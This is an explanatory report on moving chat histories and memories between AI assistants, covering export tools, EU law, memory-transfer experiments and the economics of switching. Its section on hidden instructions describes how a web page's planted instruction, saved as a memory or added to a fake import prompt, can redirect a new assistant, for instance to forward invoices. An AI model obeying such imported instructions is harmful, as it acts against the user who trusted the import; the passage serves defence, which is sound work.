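Users of ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces can't export their data themselves, and OpenAI refers them to the workspace owner. This is consistent with the Data Act, which gives switching rights to the customer that signed the contract, usually the employer. But an employee who wants to try a different assistant with their own chat history needs the employer's help. OpenAI also advises people who move a personal account into such a workspace to export their data first, because they may not be able to afterwards.

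Users can export their data from Claude's privacy settings by choosing a date range, and they receive a download link by email. They can get the memories Claude has stored separately, by copying the list in the settings or asking Claude to write them out word for word. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* suggests saving the result as a backup or taking it to another service.

Bendinelli describes the usual chatbot export as a JSON file with prompts, responses, timestamps, metadata and references to files. A reference may be only a file's name, so users should check that the archive contains the files themselves. Google, Microsoft and Meta must answer Article 20 requests for conversations with Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, just as OpenAI and Anthropic must for their own assistants. Users of Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI can also get a summary of the information the assistant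 has about them by asking for it in the chat.

### Asking the old assistant for a summary

If Marta moves to Claude, Anthropic gives her a prompt to paste into a chat with her old assistant. The prompt asks for every stored memory and anything else the assistant has learned from past conversations, with dates and in her own words where possible. It lists categories such as instructions about tone, family details, projects and corrections, and tells the assistant not to summarise or leave anything out. Marta copies the answer, deletes whatever she doesn't want to share and pastes the rest into Claude's settings. Claude extracts the key information and stores it as separate entries that she can review. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* says the import takes less than a minute.

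This method avoids much of the legal uncertainty about memories. Marta uses the prompt to ask the assistant what it has learned about her, so the answer may include conclusions from her inferred profile, which the regulators' guidelines exclude from Article 20. The two companies don't need to agree on a file format, because a language model can read ordinary text.

The main weakness is that a language model writes the export. It can include only what the software has loaded into its context window, which may leave out most of Marta's 1,400 chats. The prompt ends with a question about whether the list is complete, but a model without access to everything in storage can't answer reliably. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* tells users to check ChatGPT's memory setting before pasting in the prompt.

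The method also depends on the old provider's assistant answering the prompt in full, which no law clearly requires. But a provider that trained its assistant to refuse would have trouble reconciling this with the GDPR's ban on hindering transfers.

Claude may discard more information during an import. Anthropic designed Claude's memory to focus on work, and warns that it may not keep imported personal details. Claude would probably keep Marta's notes on her piano lessons, but it might lose the information about her migraines, in which case she would have to add it again. Anthropic still calls imports experimental and says that Claude doesn't always incorporate them successfully.

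Google offers the same method for Gemini with a different prompt. In the version that 9to5Google published, the user asks the old assistant to go through past conversations and "sum up what you know about me". A summary is easier for Marta to check than a long list, but it will probably lose more of her wording.

### Uploading the full archive

Gemini also accepts a complete chat history. The user requests an export from the old provider, waits for the ZIP file and uploads it in Gemini's settings. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can upload up to five files a day, each no larger than 5 GB, and the process may take up to a day. The old chats then appear in Gemini's menu, marked with an icon, and the user can search and continue them. Google gives export instructions only for ChatGPT and Claude, so people who leave Copilot or Meta AI can't be sure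 that Gemini will read their archives.

The upload transfers only the text of the chats. Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini* explains that the upload leaves out project files and any images or files generated in the old app. Marta would have to upload her 60 files again and rebuild her teaching project by hand.

| | Pasted summary | Archive uploaded to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Text of old chats | No | Yes |
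| Memories and inferred preferences | What the old assistant lists | Only what appears in the chats |
| Custom instructions | If the old assistant lists them | No, but the user can paste them in separately |
| Project files and generated images | No | No |
| Connections to email and calendar | No | No |
| Time needed when leaving ChatGPT | Minutes | Up to eight days |

The two methods complement each other, and someone moving to Gemini can use both. A user can upload a newer archive later, which adds new conversations and overwrites the ones imported before. If the user has continued an imported chat in Gemini, the second upload might overwrite those additions. Repeated uploads are a slow, manual substitute for the continuous access that the DMA requires gatekeepers to provide.

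According to Google's help page as of April 2026, the company uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. Marta's archive includes many messages about her brother's divorce. Under the regulators' portability guidelines, a new provider probably shouldn't use them this way.

### Availability in Europe

Google launched both import methods on 26 March 2026, but a footnote in the launch announcement, *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), excludes the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The tools reached the UK on 29 April, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports that the import tools arrived together with Gemini's memory feature, which may explain the delay, since an import is of little use to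 an assistant without memory. Users in the European Economic Area initially received a limited version of Gemini's personalisation, according to heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features*. The import tools are available only to adults with personal accounts, not work or school accounts.

### Moving into ChatGPT

OpenAI has no comparable way to rebuild an ordinary chat history, even for someone moving between two ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* tells users to upload the exported conversation file to a new chat, where ChatGPT can consult it. The upload doesn't recreate the old chats or transfer memories, custom instructions or other settings. The export is therefore a good record of the conversations, but even ChatGPT can't restore an account from it.

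OpenAI offers much more to people who use agents for programming and office work. By August 2026, its desktop app could import a user's setup from Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork and from Cursor, an AI code editor. According to the newsletter GenAI Unplugged, the import includes instruction files, project folders, settings for connected services, project memories from Claude Code and the last 30 days of chats.

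Switching between coding agents works better than importing data into a chatbot because much of the context is already on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, looks for files on the computer and in the open project, imports what it can and offers to continue with the rest. The old provider doesn't have to produce an export, and nobody has to decide which files count as "provided" data. European users may benefit less, as Codex's memory feature wasn't available in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland at launch, according to OpenAI's *Memories*.

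### Shared formats and the Model Context Protocol

Each company chooses its own labels for the data in a JSON file, so a user's message might be labeled "prompt" in one archive and "human" in another. A data model solves this by fixing which fields a conversation contains and what they mean. DTI and Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, have published one for conversation histories.

The Data Transfer Initiative's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) argued that ad hoc downloads are no substitute for end-to-end portability. End-to-end portability requires a shared data model and adapters, which are programs that translate between each company's format and the shared one. For five assistants to read each other's archives directly, developers would have to write 20 translators. With a shared data model they would need ten, one for export and one for import at each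 company.

Google built its importer without waiting for such an agreement. A large company can easily write a few translators and update them whenever a competitor changes its archive, so a shared format would help small newcomers most. It would also help preserve details that a simple text import can lose, such as which file belonged to which message.

DTI has also drawn up principles for AI portability, which Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) published. Under these principles, users should be able to download their personal data and have it sent directly to another AI service, in a structured and well-documented format. This includes personal data that a service uses to customise its behaviour, but not training data or model weights. Transfers should follow an open technical specification and be reciprocal, meaning that a service that imports data should also export it.

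The principle on customisation would settle the dispute over Marta's memories in her favour, including those the model wrote without being asked. It would probably cover her inferred profile too. But the principles are voluntary, and companies don't yet follow all of them. For example, Android Authority reported at the launch of Gemini's import tool that it has no direct link to other chatbots. In March 2026, DTI concluded that "We aren't there yet," though it welcomed Anthropic's experiments with memory transfers.

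The Model Context Protocol connects assistants to outside services. A Gmail link that uses it works the same way in Claude, Copilot and Jan, a program that people run on their own computers. But the protocol doesn't define what a memory is or how a project is organised, so two assistants that support it may still be unable to read each other's memories.

Moure and colleagues propose extending the protocol with a standard way for applications to share memory. A user could then choose an independent "hub" to store conversations, summaries and embeddings, which each assistant would read and update. To switch, the user would connect a new assistant to the same hub, without exporting anything. They see market incentives as the key challenge, since a company that keeps its users' memories to itself has little reason to move them to a hub it doesn't control. Independent developers, such as SMJAI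 in *open-memory-protocol*, have also proposed memory formats, but a format helps people switch only if the assistants they use adopt it.

Some tools work without the cooperation of the companies that make the assistants. DTI describes context-use, an open-source program from Fabric that turns archives such as ChatGPT conversations and Instagram stories into context for an AI agent. The program runs on the user's own computer, and the agent never gets access to the original accounts.

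### Hidden instructions and false memories

An import can carry an attack from one assistant to another. Suppose Marta's old assistant summarised a web page containing a hidden instruction for AI systems to recommend a certain online shop. If the assistant saved that instruction as one of her preferences, the memory summary she pastes into Claude will include it. An attacker could also publish a fake "import prompt" with added instructions. A malicious instruction saved in memory can affect every later session, whereas one in a single chat normally stops having an effect when the chat ends.

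The new assistant can't reject all instructions in an import, because many are legitimate. Anthropic's prompt includes a request for the user's standing instructions on how to respond. A sensible importer would accept "keep answers short" but require Marta's confirmation for any instruction that makes the assistant act, such as "send a copy of every invoice to this address". It should treat everything else as information to consult, never as commands.

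False facts are a less dramatic but probably more common problem. If Marta's memories are like the ones Dash and colleagues studied, about nine of the 100 are doubtful. At the old service, she could compare them with the chats they came from. After a pasted import, the guess that she is planning to leave her job appears in the same list as the fact that she teaches on Saturdays, and the new assistant has no transcript to check the guess against. An uploaded archive preserves that evidence, so it is worth using one as well where possible.

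Most users can best protect themselves by reading the summary before pasting it. Reading a hundred short entries takes a few minutes, whereas few users would reread 1,400 chats before uploading them. Users can check Claude's separate entries again after the import, and Gemini lets them delete everything that came from one archive. Companies could also mark imported memories with their source and date, and give them less weight than what the user says in the current chat. DTI's vetting of companies that receive data protects against dishonest recipients, but it can't detect false statements in a user's file.

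Bendinelli acknowledges that imports carry security risks but thinks they are probably no worse than those AI companies already face. That is plausible as far as the type of attack is concerned, since assistants already read untrusted web pages and emails. But users choose to import this text and may trust it more than a web page. No published study appears to have tested an attack through these import tools, so it isn't known how often one would succeed.

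### Legal duty or competition

AI companies offer import tools mostly because of competition. None of the four EU laws requires a new provider to accept a user's old chats, and Google first launched its importer outside the EU. Sanglaji writes that it can feel "daunting" to start over with an assistant that doesn't know you, and Google tells visitors to its transfer page that "it's free to switch". Android Authority saw the tool as an attempt to overcome ChatGPT's advantage, since people tend to stay with the chatbot that has their history. Google was still advertising the tool in *ICYMI* (2026) on 19 November.

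Anthropic promoted its import tool at a favourable time. The tool came just as the Pentagon was dropping Anthropic for OpenAI after an ethical conflict, according to ITdaily's *Anthropic launches import tool to switch between AI platforms*. In the same month, DTI observed that people were choosing assistants for their makers' values, sometimes as an immediate reaction to the news, and that providers were guiding them through the transfer.

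The law had more influence on exports, which became common largely because of the GDPR. Gemini's archive import depends on the downloads that OpenAI and Anthropic provide. DTI hopes these downloads will continue but "cannot be certain". If a company removed its download button, people in the EU could still demand their messages under Article 20, while users elsewhere might have only the pasted summary.

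This division follows from the companies' incentives. Competition alone is more likely to produce import tools than export tools, because imports win customers and exports can lose them. Even import tools appear mainly where a company has users to gain. For example, OpenAI's chatbot had the advantage in stored histories, and the company has built its most complete import tool for people who use rival coding and office agents.

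## Whether memory still works after it is moved to another model

When a user pastes a summary from an old assistant into a new one, the text arrives unchanged, but the new assistant may still answer the user's questions worse than the old one. This can happen because the old model didn't write down the relevant fact, the new system doesn't find it when a question comes up, or the new model misreads it. Several experiments from 2026 measure how much each of these failures matters.

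### A stored fact that changes meaning

Suppose Marta tells her assistant in February, "I'm raising my lesson fee to €40 next month if the parents agree." The assistant saves the sentence as a memory. Ten days later, she mentions in another chat that two parents objected, so she is keeping the fee at €35. In November, she switches to a new assistant and asks it to write an invoice.

If the old assistant never saved the later message, the moved memory contains only the planned increase, and even an excellent new model can't recover what is missing. If the old assistant saved both, a search for "lesson fee" might still return only the plan. If the search returns both without dates, the new model can't reliably determine which came later. Without a date, "next month" would also be misread as December. One model might ask Marta what she charges, while another might bill the parents €40. Her two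 original messages, with their dates, would show which fee applies.

### What the old model leaves out

In September 2026, Ankit Goyal and Jaideep Ray published *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, a controlled test of moving memory between models. They scripted 48 artificial histories and asked 160 questions about each, covering simple facts, changes over time and contradictions. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them from training. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each turned the histories into memories, then answered questions using their own memories and the other model's. Comparing each model's two scores separates the effect of the move from the model's general ability.

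The models stored memories either as free-form notes or as lists of facts in a fixed form, such as "project A, deadline, Friday". The notes were much like the summaries that users paste into Claude or Gemini.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Free-form notes | Facts in a fixed form |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with its own memory | 37.6% | 84.6% |
| Llama with Qwen's memory | 47.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen with its own memory | 47.2% | 98.8% |
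| Qwen with Llama's memory | 33.9% | 98.8% |

Facts stored in a fixed form survived the move to another model almost perfectly. However, Goyal and Ray had designed the form around the facts in their test, and nobody has a form that covers everything a person might tell an assistant over two years.

With notes, the result depended on the direction of the move. Qwen lost 13 points when it used Llama's notes, while Llama gained 10 points from Qwen's. The average loss across both directions was close to zero, which would hide a serious problem for anyone moving from Llama to Qwen. The difference seems to come from the quality of the notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the evidence needed to answer the questions and Llama's kept 65%, although both models had the same storage allowance.

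Goyal and Ray also supplied the missing evidence step by step to find where the notes had failed. About 80% of the shortfall arose when the model wrote the notes. In a partial test, rewriting them in the new model's style recovered none of the shortfall, so the problem was missing content rather than unfamiliar wording.

When a new model tried to improve inherited notes without the original history, it never reached 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never did because it reached its output limit before finishing, so a full history is useful only to a system that can process all of it.

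When someone switches assistants by pasting in a summary written by the old one, the result depends on the old assistant. A poor summary from a weak assistant will limit how well a better assistant performs.

### Why embeddings have to be rebuilt

Embeddings, the lists of numbers behind Marta's search index, don't work with another model, because each model's training gives the numbers a different meaning.

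A simplified example uses two numbers per text, although real embeddings often have a thousand or more. The old model gives Marta's note about her fee the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and her note about a recital (0.1, 0.9). The new model happens to use the second number for money, and turns her question "What do I charge?" into (0.2, 0.8). A common similarity measure multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The fee note scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and the recital note scores 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, so the search returns the recital note.

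Comparing embeddings from different models produces no error message if they have the same length, because the calculation still works. Goyal and Ray showed the effect by upgrading an embedding model whose old and new versions both produce 1,024 numbers per text. The reading models answered 42.6% of questions correctly with the old index, 47.5% with an index of half old and half new embeddings, and 54.5% with a fully rebuilt index.

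Plain text avoids this problem because every model converts the words into its own numbers each time it reads them. In the experiment, rebuilding the index from the text cost only about 1.3 cents per history.

A search can still miss things after the index is rebuilt. In this experiment, the search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time, even with no change of model, and such misses caused 81% of the shortfall when the models relied on retrieved passages. The experiment used a basic search method, and a better one would probably find more. A user who changes models may blame the new one for forgetting something that the search never retrieved.

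### How the new model interprets what it finds

Two models can also read the same sentence differently. *Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026) gives the example "The deadline was moved, but only if the client signs off". The sentence doesn't say whether the client has signed off, so each model has to rely on its own assumptions about whether the deadline has moved.

Researchers tested whether clearer wording would make models agree more with one another. They generated 176 artificial memories and gave them to three models from different families in three versions: the raw sentence, a rewrite that spelled out its conditions and dates, and a rewrite that also stated the emotion involved. They scored how well the models' answers matched from 0 to 1.

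Factual agreement was 0.730 for the raw sentences, 0.739 for the clearer ones and 0.735 with the emotion added, differences small enough that they could be due to chance. Agreement about emotions rose from 0.682 for the raw sentences to 0.732 for the fullest version. This increase was statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for six comparisons.

The test suggests that ambiguous wording is not the main reason models disagree, which fits Goyal and Ray's finding that style mattered little. It doesn't show that models interpret memories the same way. By Vadnere and Lonarkar's own estimate, it would have needed 10 to 15 times as many memories to detect an effect as small as the one they observed. They also didn't measure how much a single model's answers vary from run to run, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement came from using different models.

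Two narrower experiments found that one model can benefit from another's memory, though often less than from its own. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected transcripts of spoken requests. Its word error rate fell from 6.68% to 6.08% with a memory written by a MiniMax model, and to 3.94% with one it wrote itself. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) reports that models often did better with another model's memory than with none, and that performance fell more when the subject matter changed than when the model did. However, the memories in both experiments contained lessons about how to do a task, not facts about a person.

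### Moves that keep the original records

*MIGRO* (2026) presents a memory system designed to stay usable when the model is replaced. It stores each statement with its speaker, time and order, and selects the relevant ones only when asked a question. The researchers built memories with a small Qwen model, passed them to models from other families, and tested those models on 1,986 questions about ten long conversations from LoCoMo, a standard memory test.

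The score fell from 54.1 out of 100 with Qwen to 45.7 after the memory was moved to Mistral 7B, but the fall came from Mistral's weaker performance on the test rather than from the move. In a matched comparison, Mistral scored 45.5 with the inherited memory and 45.2 when the researchers used Mistral to rebuild the memory from the full history. Phi, the next model in the chain, scored 49.7 both ways. On another route, the score rose to 57.4 with Ministral 14B and 66.3 with Gemma 26B. The researchers didn't rebuild the memory for these two models, so nobody can tell whether anything was lost in those moves.

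A new model could also add to the memory it inherited. When Mistral added the second half of a history to a memory that Qwen had started, it scored 45.1, compared with 45.2 for a complete rebuild. The developers tested their own system, and they chose how to combine the LoCoMo scores only after the runs.

In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied facts that an assistant has to work out. They simulated twelve months of a person's emails, messages, appointments and tasks, and had a model derive 48 facts from them. Most were simple, such as a friend's employer. Six depended on the person's own definitions, such as "important contacts", meaning people they had met a certain number of times in recent weeks.

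In three main tests, a new model of similar, larger or smaller size replaced the old one and derived the facts again. At least 97% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. Of the 41 failures, 32 concerned the personal definitions. Results varied more with five other replacement models, three of which did not meet the researchers' threshold. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, lost about 5% of the correct answers.

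These results differ from the 13-point loss in Goyal and Ray's test, most likely because *MIGRO* and *MemShift* kept the original records, while Goyal and Ray's readers had only another model's notes. The comparison is rough because the studies also used different models and questions, but Goyal and Ray's repair test supports this explanation.

### Noticing an error and correcting it

Memory also has to stay correct after it is moved. Xu and colleagues distinguish detection (noticing that a stored fact may be out of date) from repair (working out its new value). When the simulated person changed a definition, a memory system that never detected the change had the correct value for about 7.5% of the affected facts. Another system detected nearly every change and used a small Qwen model to derive the facts again, but had the correct value for only about 6.7%. A test of final answers alone would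 show that the two performed about equally badly, but not that the first failed at detection and the second at repair, which need different remedies.

Repair depended on both the model and how many of the records it received. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly re-derived 50.0% of the changed definition-based facts from a selection of the records and 91.8% from all of them. The small Qwen model re-derived only 7.1% from all the records. A complete history therefore helps most when someone moves to a strong model, as most people who switch are presumably trying to do.

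### Research systems and real assistants

None of these experiments moved a user's memory from one commercial assistant to another. Goyal and Ray used open models much smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude, as did *MIGRO*. Vadnere and Lonarkar included two closed models, and *MemShift* used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but only through an API and with the researchers' own memory software. Stronger models would probably write better notes, so the percentages don't predict how much a user would lose by moving from ChatGPT to Claude. But no model, whatever its size, can recover a fact that exists only in a history it doesn't have.

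*FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. It tested whether an assistant discloses what it has kept, which pasted summaries depend on, but it didn't test a move. In one test, when asked a general question about the user, ChatGPT disclosed 31% of the personal attributes, Copilot 18%, Gemini 17% and Claude 6%.

A low figure can mean that an assistant stored little or that it disclosed little. In a further comparison, ChatGPT had retained 47 percentage points more than it revealed in reply to a general question, while Claude's gap was 3.6 points. The detailed prompts that Anthropic and Google provide for imports may work better than a general question, but the audit is a good reason not to assume that an assistant's description of its own memory is complete.

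### What a usable export contains

The original conversations are the most useful thing to export. A new provider can use them to write its own notes, rebuild the search index and check doubtful memories.

Exporting only the conversations is not ideal either, so an export should include the memories too. In Goyal and Ray's test, Llama and Qwen answered 71% and 91% of questions correctly when they read the full transcript each time, but those transcripts fitted into the models' context windows, and Marta's 1,400 chats may not. Xu and colleagues also tested a system that stored no memories and searched the records afresh for every question. It was 26 points less accurate than their best memory, though that memory used rules the researchers had written to compute the right values. Existing memories also contain corrections that Marta made in the settings and never typed in a chat.

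Each memory also needs a date. *MIGRO* gives the example of a project budget that starts at 17 and later becomes 18 and then 19. A memory that keeps only the latest figure can't be used to answer "What was the budget originally?" Vadnere and Lonarkar propose storing the time a memory was recorded, the period in which it is valid and the original wording beside any rewritten version. For Marta's fee, the time of recording alone would show that "next month" meant March.

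A memory should identify the conversation it came from. In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed labeling every stored memory with its origin and version. Xu and colleagues tried something similar when they exported a memory to a second program. The second program worked as well as the original when it had a record of what each fact depended on, but detected none of the later changes without that record. Xu and colleagues point out that the result follows from the design of their system, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often real imports would fail.

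The conversations in a full export like this reveal much more than a list of facts would, including about other people. Goyal and Ray recommend keeping the original history encrypted, with limited access and a deletion date. Users could also leave out whole projects, though the new assistant's memory of those subjects would be weaker.

The GDPR's requirement of a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable" format lets the new provider's software open the file and tell one field from another, but it doesn't guarantee that the file contains enough for an assistant to work as well as before. A JSON file with a hundred undated sentences could meet the standard and still lead the new assistant to write an incorrect invoice for €40.

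Marta's best argument for getting the dates is that regulators advise including enough metadata for another program to interpret the data. A link between a memory and its source is harder to claim under the GDPR because the provider's software created the link. She could argue that the link is metadata needed to understand the memory, but the provider could reply that the memory is readable without it.

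## Whether portability makes users switch

A user with a complete export of their chats may still have no reason to leave. Whether portability leads to switching depends on how good the rival assistant is, what the user loses in the move and how much work it takes.

### A simple model

A user switches when the rival's advantage exceeds the value of the context lost in the move plus the effort of moving:

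A > (1 − s) × C + E

A is what the rival's better answers or lower price would be worth to the user over the next year. C is the value of the stored context over the same year, and s is the share of that value the user keeps after moving. E is the effort of moving, including the time spent exporting and importing data. Without portability, s is zero and the user loses all of C.

Suppose Marta's brother is also thinking of switching, but he only asks his assistant for an occasional recipe. All the amounts below are invented.

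| | Brother (light user) | Marta (heavy user) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's advantage | €20 | €60 |
| Value of stored context | €10 | €150 |
| Effort of moving without data | €5 | €10 |
| Cost of switching without portability | €10 + €5 = €15 | €150 + €10 = €160 |
| Effort of moving with data | €15 | €20 |
| Cost of switching if 80% of the context's value survives | €2 + €15 = €17 | €30 + €20 = €50 |

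Marta stays with her current assistant if she can't take her data with her, and switches if she can, provided enough of her context's value carries over. If only 60% does, she loses €60 of context, the move costs her €80 in total, and she stays. She needs about 73% to carry over, so a right to export helps her only if the new assistant can make good use of the data she brings. Her brother switches either way, and he wouldn't bother to export his data because the effort would outweigh the value of the context he'd keep.

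Users have little reason to switch to an assistant that is no better than their current one, even if switching is easy. A user who keeps both assistants doesn't lose the context stored in the first, so portability mainly makes the second more useful.

### What economic theory predicts

The usual argument for portability follows from this model. When switching is easier, more people are willing to do it, newcomers can attract them with smaller improvements, and established companies have to work harder to keep them. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) summarises the research behind this view and adds that limited interoperability helps established companies keep their users. However, the argument assumes that the amount of stored data is fixed, but people may share more with a company if they know they can take their data with them.

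Lam and Liu (2019), in *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?*, built a model around this possibility. An established company has the market to itself at first, and users decide how much data to give it. Later a newcomer arrives with a better basic service. The established company also offers services based on data it has derived, such as recommendations, which users can't take with them. To win users, the newcomer's basic service must be better by more than:

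(1 − λ + v) × q

Here q is the amount of data a user has provided, λ is the share of it that is portable, and v is the value of the services derived from each unit of data. If v is 3 and a user has provided 10 units, the newcomer needs an advantage of 40 without portability and 30 with full portability. But if portability leads the user to provide 15 units instead of 10, the newcomer needs an advantage of 45, which makes entry harder than it was without portability.

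This reversal holds at every level of portability only if v is greater than 2, meaning the derived services are worth more than twice as much as direct use of the same data. Without derived services, portability always helps the newcomer in this model. Lam and Liu also assume that users are all alike, use one service at a time and think ahead about leaving. They further assume that companies don't compete on price and that the newcomer can't match the derived services.

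Some of this fits AI assistants well, since the regulators' guidelines exclude inferred profiles from portability. But a new assistant can write its own memories from a user's old chats, which reduces the old one's advantage, and many people use several assistants. Probably few users tell an assistant more about themselves because they could export the information later, although Lam and Liu cite a US programme for sharing household energy data as evidence that people respond this way.

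Krämer and Stüdlein (2019) find different side effects in *Data portability, data disclosure and data-induced switching costs*. In their model, portability gives the established company less incentive to protect privacy, and the newcomer charges more. The newcomer's customers end up worse off and the established company's customers better off. The higher price matters less where the newcomer's assistant is free.

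*Data portability and competition* (Jeon and Menicucci, 2023) examines the benefits that companies offer to attract users they expect to lock in. Portability makes companies compete harder for users who would otherwise be locked in, but it also makes them less willing to offer those early benefits. Under some conditions, both users and companies gain from portability. A generous free version of an AI assistant could be one such benefit, and companies might make it less generous if users could leave easily. *The Impact of Data Portability on Platform Competition* finds that lower switching costs can even hurt newcomers, because the established company responds to them more aggressively.

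An export system also costs a small company more in proportion to its revenue, and *From Rights to Remedies* (Kapu, 2025) lists this burden among the main weaknesses of the GDPR's portability right. The DMA largely avoids the problem because it binds only gatekeepers. Under either law, however, portability could weaken OpenAI's hold on its users mainly to the advantage of another very large company, such as Google, which has more money than a start-up to build and advertise an import tool.

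### Evidence from phones, banks and online platforms

Mobile number portability lets people keep their phone number when they change operator. Ferreira and Telang (2016) point out in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* that, in theory, prices can rise or fall when switching costs fall. A company can charge locked-in customers more, but it also has a reason to attract new ones with low prices.

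Lyons (2006), in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability*, compared countries over time and found that prices fell and more customers left their operator where number transfers were rapid, for example under five days, but not where they were slower. *Mobile Number Portability in Europe* (2006) similarly attributes part of the difference in use of number portability between European countries to the speed and price of a transfer.

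Heavy users gained the most from wireless number portability in the United States. According to *The economic impact of wireless number portability*, average prices fell by 0.97% for the plans with the fewest minutes, 4.84% for medium plans and 6.81%, or about $10 a month, for the largest. This resembles the example of Marta and her brother, in which portability matters only to the heavy user.

Companies may also cut prices before anyone leaves. Toll-free numbers in the US became portable in May 1993. Preliminary results in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* indicate that AT&T reduced its margins on contracts that included toll-free calls as the date approached. Customers who never switch can therefore benefit from portability, and a count of switchers would not measure that benefit.

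But portability can also lead to higher fees. In *Mobile Number Portability*, Buehler and Haucap (2004) use a model to show that when customers keep their numbers, callers may no longer be able to tell which network they are calling. Operators can then charge more for connecting those calls, which may cancel out the customers' gains.

British banking gives reason not to expect too much switching from portability. Customers can move a current account, including regular payments such as a salary, within seven days, but Giovannetti and Siciliani (2020) report in *The Impact of Data Portability on Platform Competition* that switching stayed below 5%. Over the previous decade, switching had risen materially in insurance and household energy without any data portability. They suggest this is because insurance policies and fixed energy prices expire, which prompts customers to compare offers, while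 bank accounts have no renewal date.

An AI subscription continues until the user cancels it, and a free account has no renewal date. Some people may instead be prompted to compare assistants by new models or news about AI companies. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that new models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between many companies' models, gained users quickly and then levelled off within weeks. Some releases mainly attracted new users, and others took demand from competing models. But developers can change models more easily than private users can, because developers' own software usually keeps the context.

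Open banking lets customers give other companies continuing access to their account data, rather than transferring it once. The International Center for Law & Economics (2020) called the British version the most significant use of portability as a remedy for weak competition, and noted that it requires interoperability. A customer can use it to connect a budgeting app without leaving the bank, so its success may show up more in customers using several services at once than in switching. The technical standard can come from the industry or from regulators. Moure and colleagues contrast the US, where a standard developed through the market, with the EU and UK, which require banks to open their systems.

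Social networks and browsers provide less evidence. Google has let people download data from many of its products since 2011 and added Google Search in 2016, yet Google remained dominant. Lam and Liu see this as consistent with their model. A simpler explanation is that few people thought a rival search engine was better, and those who did had little use for a file of old searches.

### What AI assistants share with these markets

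A phone number has the same format on every network and works exactly as before after a transfer, so customers who change operator don't need to check it. AI assistants have no common format for memories, and context can become less useful when it is moved. A private teacher who switches assistants, for example, has to check whether her lesson prices carried over.

When people move a phone number or a British bank account, they usually ask the new provider, which arranges the transfer. But no EU law requires the provider of a user's new AI assistant to accept chats from the old one. Such a duty is possible, at least for a dominant company. Kapu describes a Turkish competition decision that required Sahibinden, a classified advertising site, to support transfers in both directions with real-time updates.

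Pasting a summary into a new assistant is already simple. A full ChatGPT archive can take longer to arrive than a successful phone number transfer, but the delay should matter less because the user can start using the new assistant while waiting. Switching AI assistants is therefore almost as easy as switching in the successful cases, but the standards are weaker, the receiving company has fewer duties and the result is less reliable.

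### How many people use or change assistants

Using more than one assistant is common. The best data come from *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), which surveyed 1,999 US users in June 2026 and weighted the sample to match the population of AI users by age and education. Zou works at Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) recruited respondents for *Beyond Benchmarks* in late 2025, mainly through technology forums and professional networks. *LLMartini* (2025) includes a survey of 383 people with an average age of 24.

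| Survey | What it measured | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMartini* | Use two or more models concurrently | 93% |
| Awan and colleagues | Used two or more assistants in the past six months | 82% |
| Zou | Have tried a second assistant | About 80% |
| Zou | Use different main assistants for different tasks | About 43% |

The last figure is the most useful for judging lock-in, because a person can try a second assistant once and never return to it. Even people who use several assistants often rely mainly on one. In Zou's survey, 86% of users had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77% had used Gemini, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%.

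Awan and colleagues go too far when they conclude from widespread multi-homing that switching costs are "negligible" because users can simply open another browser tab. Opening a tab makes it easy to try a rival, but all the user's existing context stays in the old assistant. A person might use Claude for programming every day and still be unwilling to move two years of personal conversations out of ChatGPT.

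Their survey also asked about actual switching. Of 45 Claude users, 14 had switched from another main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT. Another 21 people had switched to Gemini, 18 of them from ChatGPT. Only 12 of 139 ChatGPT users had come from a competitor. People do leave the market leader, then, but these figures don't measure what share of its users leave. ChatGPT was also the first assistant for most of its users, so most switchers would come from ChatGPT even if people left every assistant at the same rate.

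Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25% price rise. About 44% said they would keep their plan, and 20% said they would switch to a competitor. The rest said they would choose a cheaper plan or stop using AI tools. People don't always do what they say in a survey, but the answers suggest that many subscribers don't feel trapped.

### How much memory matters

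The most direct evidence that stored context keeps people from leaving comes from *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten people in their twenties who used several assistants. They kept a diary for four days and were then interviewed. Four sometimes stayed with a familiar assistant because explaining their background to another seemed like more effort than any likely improvement was worth. One, a wildlife photographer, said that Gemini knew he was "crazy about birds". He thought he could teach Claude the same in a day, but found the idea "just too annoying". His reasoning closely follows the inequality, and an import tool might change his decision, but a study of ten people can't show how common such reasoning is.

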